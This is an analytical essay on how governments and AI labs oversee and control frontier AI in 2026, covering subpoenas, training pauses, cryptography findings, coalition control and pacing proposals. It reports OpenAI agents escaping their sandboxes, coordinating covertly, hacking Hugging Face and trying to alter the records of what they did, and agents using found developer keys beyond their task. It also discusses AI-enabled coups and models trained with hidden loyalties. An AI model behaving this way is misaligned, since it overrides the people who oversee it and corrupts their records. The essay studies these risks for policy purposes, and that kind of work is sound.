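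The designation was less effective as a way to control a leading developer. Anthropic could lose military contracts and other customers who worked with the Pentagon. But officials gained no say over what the company trained, and Anthropic released its most capable model yet in November while the designation was still in force. The government also gave up a leading supplier's AI, which it could do without because OpenAI and Google sell similar products.

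### Investigators arrive after the event

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can force companies to hand over documents, a power the Pentagon didn't use against Anthropic. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. It reportedly wanted records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

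These demands help a government learn what a company is doing when the company would prefer not to say. Executives who lie under oath risk prison. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designed its models.

But the FTC was using its authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, so its case is easiest to make when a company has misled its customers. That authority would be harder to apply to a model that no customer had used. The process is also slow. After several months, the commission was still collecting evidence about past events. Investigators can subpoena records of an internal model, but only if they suspect there is something to ask about.

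Sometimes an accident gives outsiders a reason to look. During a test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environments. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident was difficult to keep quiet because it involved an outside company. An AI that stayed inside its test environment, or a more capable one that left no trace, would give outsiders no warning.

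### OpenAI stops its own training

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was its second pause of the summer and early autumn. The first followed the Hugging Face attack, and the company made both decisions itself.

Public accounts disagree about when OpenAI's September training pause began. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company decided to stop training only hours later. In November, OpenAI said the pause had started five days earlier than that. Outsiders had no independent record to settle the date.

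In one incident, AI agents found developer keys to the Department of Education's data, though they collected only public information. In another, they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI considered the incidents serious enough to warn the agencies, so the warning came from the company even though the AI was operating on the government's own websites.

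In one partial exception, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this, and the department said it had found no evidence of effects on its website or databases. Independent evaluators can therefore find things that a company hasn't announced, at least when its AI leaves traces on the open internet.

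Anthropic's pause was harder to see, and the public found out about it afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had suspended some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. If outsiders can't tell that a leading laboratory has paused some of its training, they would probably also struggle to tell that it had sped up.

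Knowing about the danger also didn't make the government want to act. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI risks, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot". A president might understand what a company has built and still let it carry on, whereas Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both imagine a White House that takes control once it understands.

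OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is far faster than any court or regulator could act, and fast enough for even the fastest takeoff if someone gives the order, but the company decides when to give it. In September OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it judged for itself when it had met that condition.

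### The secret cryptography findings

The most important case of 2026 for judging what a government would know was the discovery of weaknesses in the mathematics behind some online encryption. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found them while each company was testing unreleased models. In a statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

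According to VandeHei, the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the subject since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies hadn't broken the encryption in general use, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work.

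The public had seen only part of this. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The more worrying discoveries stayed secret for months. That delay is within Kokotajlo's range, though Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen not to publish the exact dates.

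Accounts differ on what the government did next. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

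In their joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, strengthened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause and argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

If the reports of a request are accurate, the NSA seems to have negotiated with the companies rather than giving them an order, even though it is probably the government body best able to judge a breakthrough in code-breaking. Perhaps it had no suitable law to invoke, or perhaps it expected the companies to agree and wanted them to keep sharing information, which an order might have discouraged.

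The early warning still succeeded, because officials learned of a dangerous capability before the public did and in time to tell organisations to change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the deadline for changing their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. But the government learned of the capability because the companies chose to disclose it.

### What would change with a large lead

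At least three companies were making similar progress in cryptography. If one had kept quiet, another might have told the NSA, and officials would then have asked the first why it hadn't. A company far ahead of its rivals wouldn't have to worry about this, because nobody else would have made the discovery and been able to report it.

Officials would also find it harder to check what such a company told them. VandeHei thought the NSA was the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. Its experts can compare a new model from Anthropic with one from OpenAI, and use either to help examine the other. If one model were several generations ahead, they would have no comparable model to use.

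Much of the government's power over the companies in 2026 came from their commercial position. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so an export order or an investigation could cost them a great deal of money, and they could also lose customers. A project that expected to control the world economy within a few months would care much less about its share price, though it would still need money for electricity and wages until then.

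Kokotajlo nevertheless expected the leading project to tell the White House, even if its leaders wanted power for themselves. If they hid it from the president, an employee might reveal it and the president might shut the project down. If they told the president first and asked for help protecting the technology from China, the president would be more likely to treat such an employee as a traitor. Kokotajlo thought probably no other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval.

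One reader objected that a president who really understood the technology wouldn't just protect the project but would take control of it, openly or behind the scenes. On either account the government would know in time, but "the government" would mean the president and a few advisers. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, and Kokotajlo points out that Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did.

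## Who should control the first transformative AI

If the president and a few advisers were the only officials who knew about the leading project, they would decide who controlled it, probably in a hurry. Governments and companies could instead decide beforehand whether to leave the first transformative AI to a private company, put one national government in charge, share control among a coalition of governments, or keep several rival projects going so that none decides the outcome alone. The choice affects who could misuse the AI, who could stop them, and how much pressure developers would face to neglect safety.

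### Four arrangements

By default, a company's AI would serve its chief executive or its governing board. Companies write their rules to run a business, and Forethought points out that nobody has tested them on political power. An AI that obeyed the chief executive would probably make that person an autocrat. If it obeyed the board, the company's largest shareholders would hold power, and they are probably a small fraction of society. The government, rival developers and the company's own staff could all object, but only if they knew what was happening and still had some leverage over the company. The pressure to cut corners would depend on how far ahead the company was.

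Democratic governments have long experience of controlling political power, and more right to exercise it than a company has. In a national project, the head of government and the project's director would be best placed to abuse the AI. Legislators, judges and voters could check them, and so could the soldiers and civil servants who carry out their orders. According to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, these workers restrain a president because they have their own values and interests. AI subordinates might not have any. LawAI suggests giving Congress a say over major government uses of AI, much as the Senate approves senior appointments. Congress's approval would offer little protection if officials could retrain the system afterwards. A national project would end the race between the country's companies, but its leaders might race even harder against a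 foreign army.

Members of a coalition could oppose a member government that became authoritarian, but they could also agree to exploit everyone outside the coalition. A coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain would have few serious competitors and so more time for safety tests, but its members would have to agree, possibly within days, on when to stop and when to continue.

Rival projects check one another, since each employs experts who can recognise another's misconduct and has a reason to expose it. But with several projects, more people could misuse a powerful AI or lose control of one. If each project independently had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, five projects would have a 41 per cent chance of causing at least one. Racing would probably also raise each project's own risk, as it does in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

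### A coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would be best if the first project became a world government. It recommends that governments lead the project, that several of them share control, and that all of them be democracies.

One reason for leaving other countries out is feasibility. A project run by a global vote would require the United States to give up a lot of power, and pressing for one might lead the United States to go ahead alone. Forethought also fears that a global electorate would be friendlier to authoritarian rule, an argument it considers its most controversial. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64 per cent of people approved of government by a strong leader or the military, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project.

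The paper also argues that the world would lose fairly little by excluding most of its people from control of the project. Moving from a single ruler to an electorate of 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This is a reasonable way to compare the range of moral views in each group, but it makes the exclusion of billions of people seem negligible. They might receive a share of the benefits, but they would have no vote if the project stopped sharing.

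Forethought wants the first arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began this way in 1964. Designing a permanent world government is very hard, and people could do it better later, with AI's help. But whoever benefited from the temporary arrangement would have a reason to keep it, and might by then be powerful enough to do so.

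Votes in the coalition would be weighted, because one vote per country would give about 100 small countries each at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The weights would also be fixed, because with one vote per person a country could take over by increasing its population. Advanced AI might make that growth very quick, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children.

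Suppose country A has 300 million people and country B has 200 million, so they start with 60 and 40 per cent of the votes. If B grew to 2 billion people, one vote per person would give it 87 per cent. Fixed votes would keep it at 40 per cent, but each citizen of B would have a tenth of the voting power of a citizen of A. Forethought acknowledges this tension but doesn't resolve it.

Countries outside the coalition might fear that it would one day rule them. They could steal the AI's weights, skip safety work to catch up, or attack. Forethought therefore recommends giving them major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Those assurances would be hard to make credible, because a project powerful enough to worry these countries could also break its word. Benefits delivered early would be more convincing than promises about what the project would do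 once it had superintelligence.

Forethought holds all these views weakly. It published the note unfinished, and the author doesn't plan to pursue this line of research. The note argues only that the possibility of a world government makes each feature more desirable, and other considerations could outweigh that.

### One project or several

A coalition that pooled its members' chips and researchers would probably absorb the separate Western companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that such a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

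While several developers compete, each has to sell good AI to keep up, so customers can buy something close to the best. A single project could keep its best AI to itself without losing business. A government could order it to share, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, but officials can reverse a policy more easily than they can suspend competition. Merging the developers into one project would also leave fewer independent experts able to find a hidden loyalty in its AI. The project would probably work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could.

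A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could have some of the same effect. Competition can also improve safety, because developers inspect one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. Customers can notice a chatbot's mistakes, but not whether it is secretly loyal to its maker.

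The effect on China is harder to predict. With more chips in one place, the United States might extend its lead enough to slow down later. But China might merge its own developers, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A president who had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause, however long the lead. Forethought lists bureaucracy among the things that might slow an American project, which would at least give safety researchers more time.

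A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and more help from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it were very large, it could have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate companies did. Forethought thinks a merger would be better at keeping AI from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the resources to respond by trying harder.

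Forethought's two notes give different advice because they start from different assumptions. If takeoff will leave one developer far ahead whatever governments do, a coalition project looks better than whichever company is leading. If several developers would otherwise stay close together, merging them into one project would create the concentration of power that the coalition would then have to control.

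### Keeping rivals level

Governments could instead try to keep several companies at the same level of capability, so that none could dominate the others. Cotra sees a conflict between this and preventing the AI itself from taking over, because a closer race leaves less time for safety work. A company six months ahead could spend five months checking its AI and still finish first, but with a rival only a week behind, it could spend only a few days. However, the six-month lead that allows time for these checks could also give the company power over everyone else.

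Cotra adds that it would be difficult to keep companies level with any precision, especially during a takeoff. If progress were ten times faster than today, two companies would have to stay within about 12 days of each other to keep the capability gap no larger than four months produces now.

If every company had to pass the same tests and wait the same length of time, they could be evenly matched without racing. That would resolve much of the conflict, but only among companies the rule covered, and a secretive or foreign company might not comply. Cotra therefore looks for ways to limit the leader's power without closing its lead.

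One of her proposals is to require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. This would stop a company from going through several generations of AI before outsiders saw the first. But it would also put dangerous models on sale as soon as a company's own researchers used them. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of what criminals might do with it. A company might also evade the rule by charging an enormous price, and it would still have the most computers to run the model on. Even so, rivals could buy the model and use it to catch up, so the rule could still make the race closer.

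Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends the milder step of sharing the strongest capabilities with several independent organisations. This would keep those capabilities from criminals more reliably, but someone would have to choose the organisations, and a company making that choice itself would probably pick ones friendly to it.

### Making the AI obey the law

Cotra also proposes that companies train their AI to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training it to do otherwise. An AI working for the army or the police would then refuse to help its maker overthrow the government.

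However, the law doesn't forbid everything that could lead to a coup. Forethought imagines a company whose AI replaces its senior engineers and follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers persuade the company that these would reduce productivity. The AI could later help plant a hidden loyalty in the next model, since doing so would be unethical but not illegal. A law-abiding AI would also be poor protection against a leader who could rewrite the law, or against a president whose orders seemed lawful until a court ruled otherwise.

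Forethought proposes rules specifically against such conduct. AI that does research should refuse to plant secret loyalties or get around security. Inspectors should then check each model, its training data and its training code for secret loyalties, and several independent groups should try to make the model break its rules.

A clean inspection result is worthless if executives can alter the model the next day, so Forethought wants security that even senior executives can't bypass. This is an unusual thing to ask of a company, because the executives hire the security staff.

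Armies could protect themselves further by buying AI from several suppliers and by never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. If one supplier's AI turned out to be disloyal, the other suppliers' AIs could resist it. But in a fast takeoff the leading supplier's AI might overpower all the others combined. Armies would also be under pressure to buy only the best AI, as Cotra fears, and they might abandon their peacetime rules during a war.

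Reports on automated research would help outsiders see such a takeoff coming. Chan and colleagues want companies to tell governments and outside auditors how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. These figures would improve estimates of r, and so of whether an intelligence explosion is likely. But companies would supply the figures, and some figures, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research AI leads, depend on judgement. Even perfect reports would only inform officials, and if only the president received them, he or she could use them to choose the best moment to take over.

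Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but still expects them to help. One person can't easily abolish oversight that belongs to another institution, and some leaders may never think of a coup unless they see an easy opportunity. Forethought argues that rivals should agree on safeguards before anyone knows who will need restraining. In late 2026 such an agreement was still possible, because Anthropic and OpenAI were so close that neither could be sure of winning.

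### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic already has a written rule against its Claude models helping anyone seize power. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should think and behave, Anthropic notes that people trying to take power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse, even if Anthropic makes the request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Helping with the most extreme attempts is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument.

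To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. These are sensible tests, but a careful plotter could split a power grab into ordinary-looking tasks that would each pass.

A more basic limit is that the constitution requires Claude not to resist correction or retraining by Anthropic through its official processes. Claude may refuse to help with a coup, but it shouldn't fight an attempt to train that refusal away. Anthropic has a good safety reason for this requirement, since it might need to correct a Claude whose values had gone wrong, but it means the refusal lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainstream, generally available models, and an executive planning a coup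 would presumably use a special one.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, addresses the subject less directly. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI committed to not letting people use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. It also barred the models from acquiring resources or evading shutdown as goals of their own. A coup would almost certainly break these rules. It is less clear what a model should do if OpenAI's leaders ordered one, because OpenAI's own rules rank above instructions from anyone else and the company can rewrite them.

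In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This would end a race at its most dangerous point, but it would also merge two competitors into one much stronger project.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival leaves the company to judge whether that rival shares its values and is close enough to succeeding. The promise also suits a race with a clear leader better than the one in late 2026, when OpenAI was level with Anthropic at the top of Epoch AI's index and could reasonably say that nobody was about to succeed first. An agreement to stop competing would probably also bring an antitrust challenge.

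### Anthropic's two plans for legislation

A law would be harder to abandon than a promise, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic produced two quite different plans for one. The earlier was a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

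By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for more on all three points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a wider effort to pace development. Government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing, and the government could block a dangerous model through a defined administrative process. Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

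The power to block would cover training and internal use as well as commercial releases. This matters for control because a company hoping to act alone would not need to release anything.

The speed limit would be a waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. It would act like the minimum generation time in Ord's argument. If each model had to wait 90 days before it could be used to build the next, a leader could go through at most about four generations a year, and a rival four months behind would trail by no more than two generations. Officials would also have up to three months to examine each model before it was used to speed up research.

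Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the delay this would cause in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, the median estimate was that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Covering every improvement is a generous assumption, because Amodei's wording applies only to "significantly greater capabilities" and a company might get round it with many small steps.

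Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow a much shorter version, and will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Lifland thought that doing this throughout takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Häggström (2026) was scornful of the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought Anthropic was offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

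Lifland and Häggström both want AI development halted, but Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replied that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a national slowdown can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. He still supported giving the government power to block models, because he trusted companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

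Others questioned whether Amodei should be designing the rules. Responding to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A rule that slows every company keeps the leader ahead. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

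The charge has some merit, but it fits the leaked bill better than the November plan. Companies seeking protection from competitors don't usually ask for officials who can stop their own training, or insist on remaining fully liable for harm. Mowshowitz instead criticized the "Race to the Top", Amodei's hope that other companies will adopt Anthropic's responsible practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. If the best practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, Anthropic is speeding up the race in exchange for small improvements in safety.

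### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but that people must also decide how capable superintelligence may become relative to themselves. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

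In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) thought this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Whether he is right depends on who can loosen the limits. They would be real if loosening them required the agreement of an independent body, but Altman and Brockman named no such body.

The limits would also need a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity on 22 November. Before training a model to follow instructions or solve problems, developers train it to predict the next fragment of a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

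The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for loss on private computer code that the models had never seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. This small drop accompanied an enormous change in ability, so a limit based on loss would have to be very precise.

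Pachocki knew that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing where rivals stand can make a close race more dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's reply that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan accepted that loss is an excellent research tool, but noted that it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. A cap on loss alone would encourage companies to rely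 more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this loophole. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov doubts we can assume that closed models behave the same way, but if they do, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be more valuable than a few weeks' delay, but it wouldn't stop progress.

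Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI needn't mean the same as 0.76 at Anthropic. A shared test would fix this only until a company trained on it. Kaplan suggested embedded evaluators as an outside check; OpenAI's two essays included no such check. Evaluators would be essential if the limits worked as Altman and Brockman hope, because the more faithfully other companies stopped at a limit, the further ahead a company could get by secretly crossing it. Under OpenAI's proposal, that company would report its own score.
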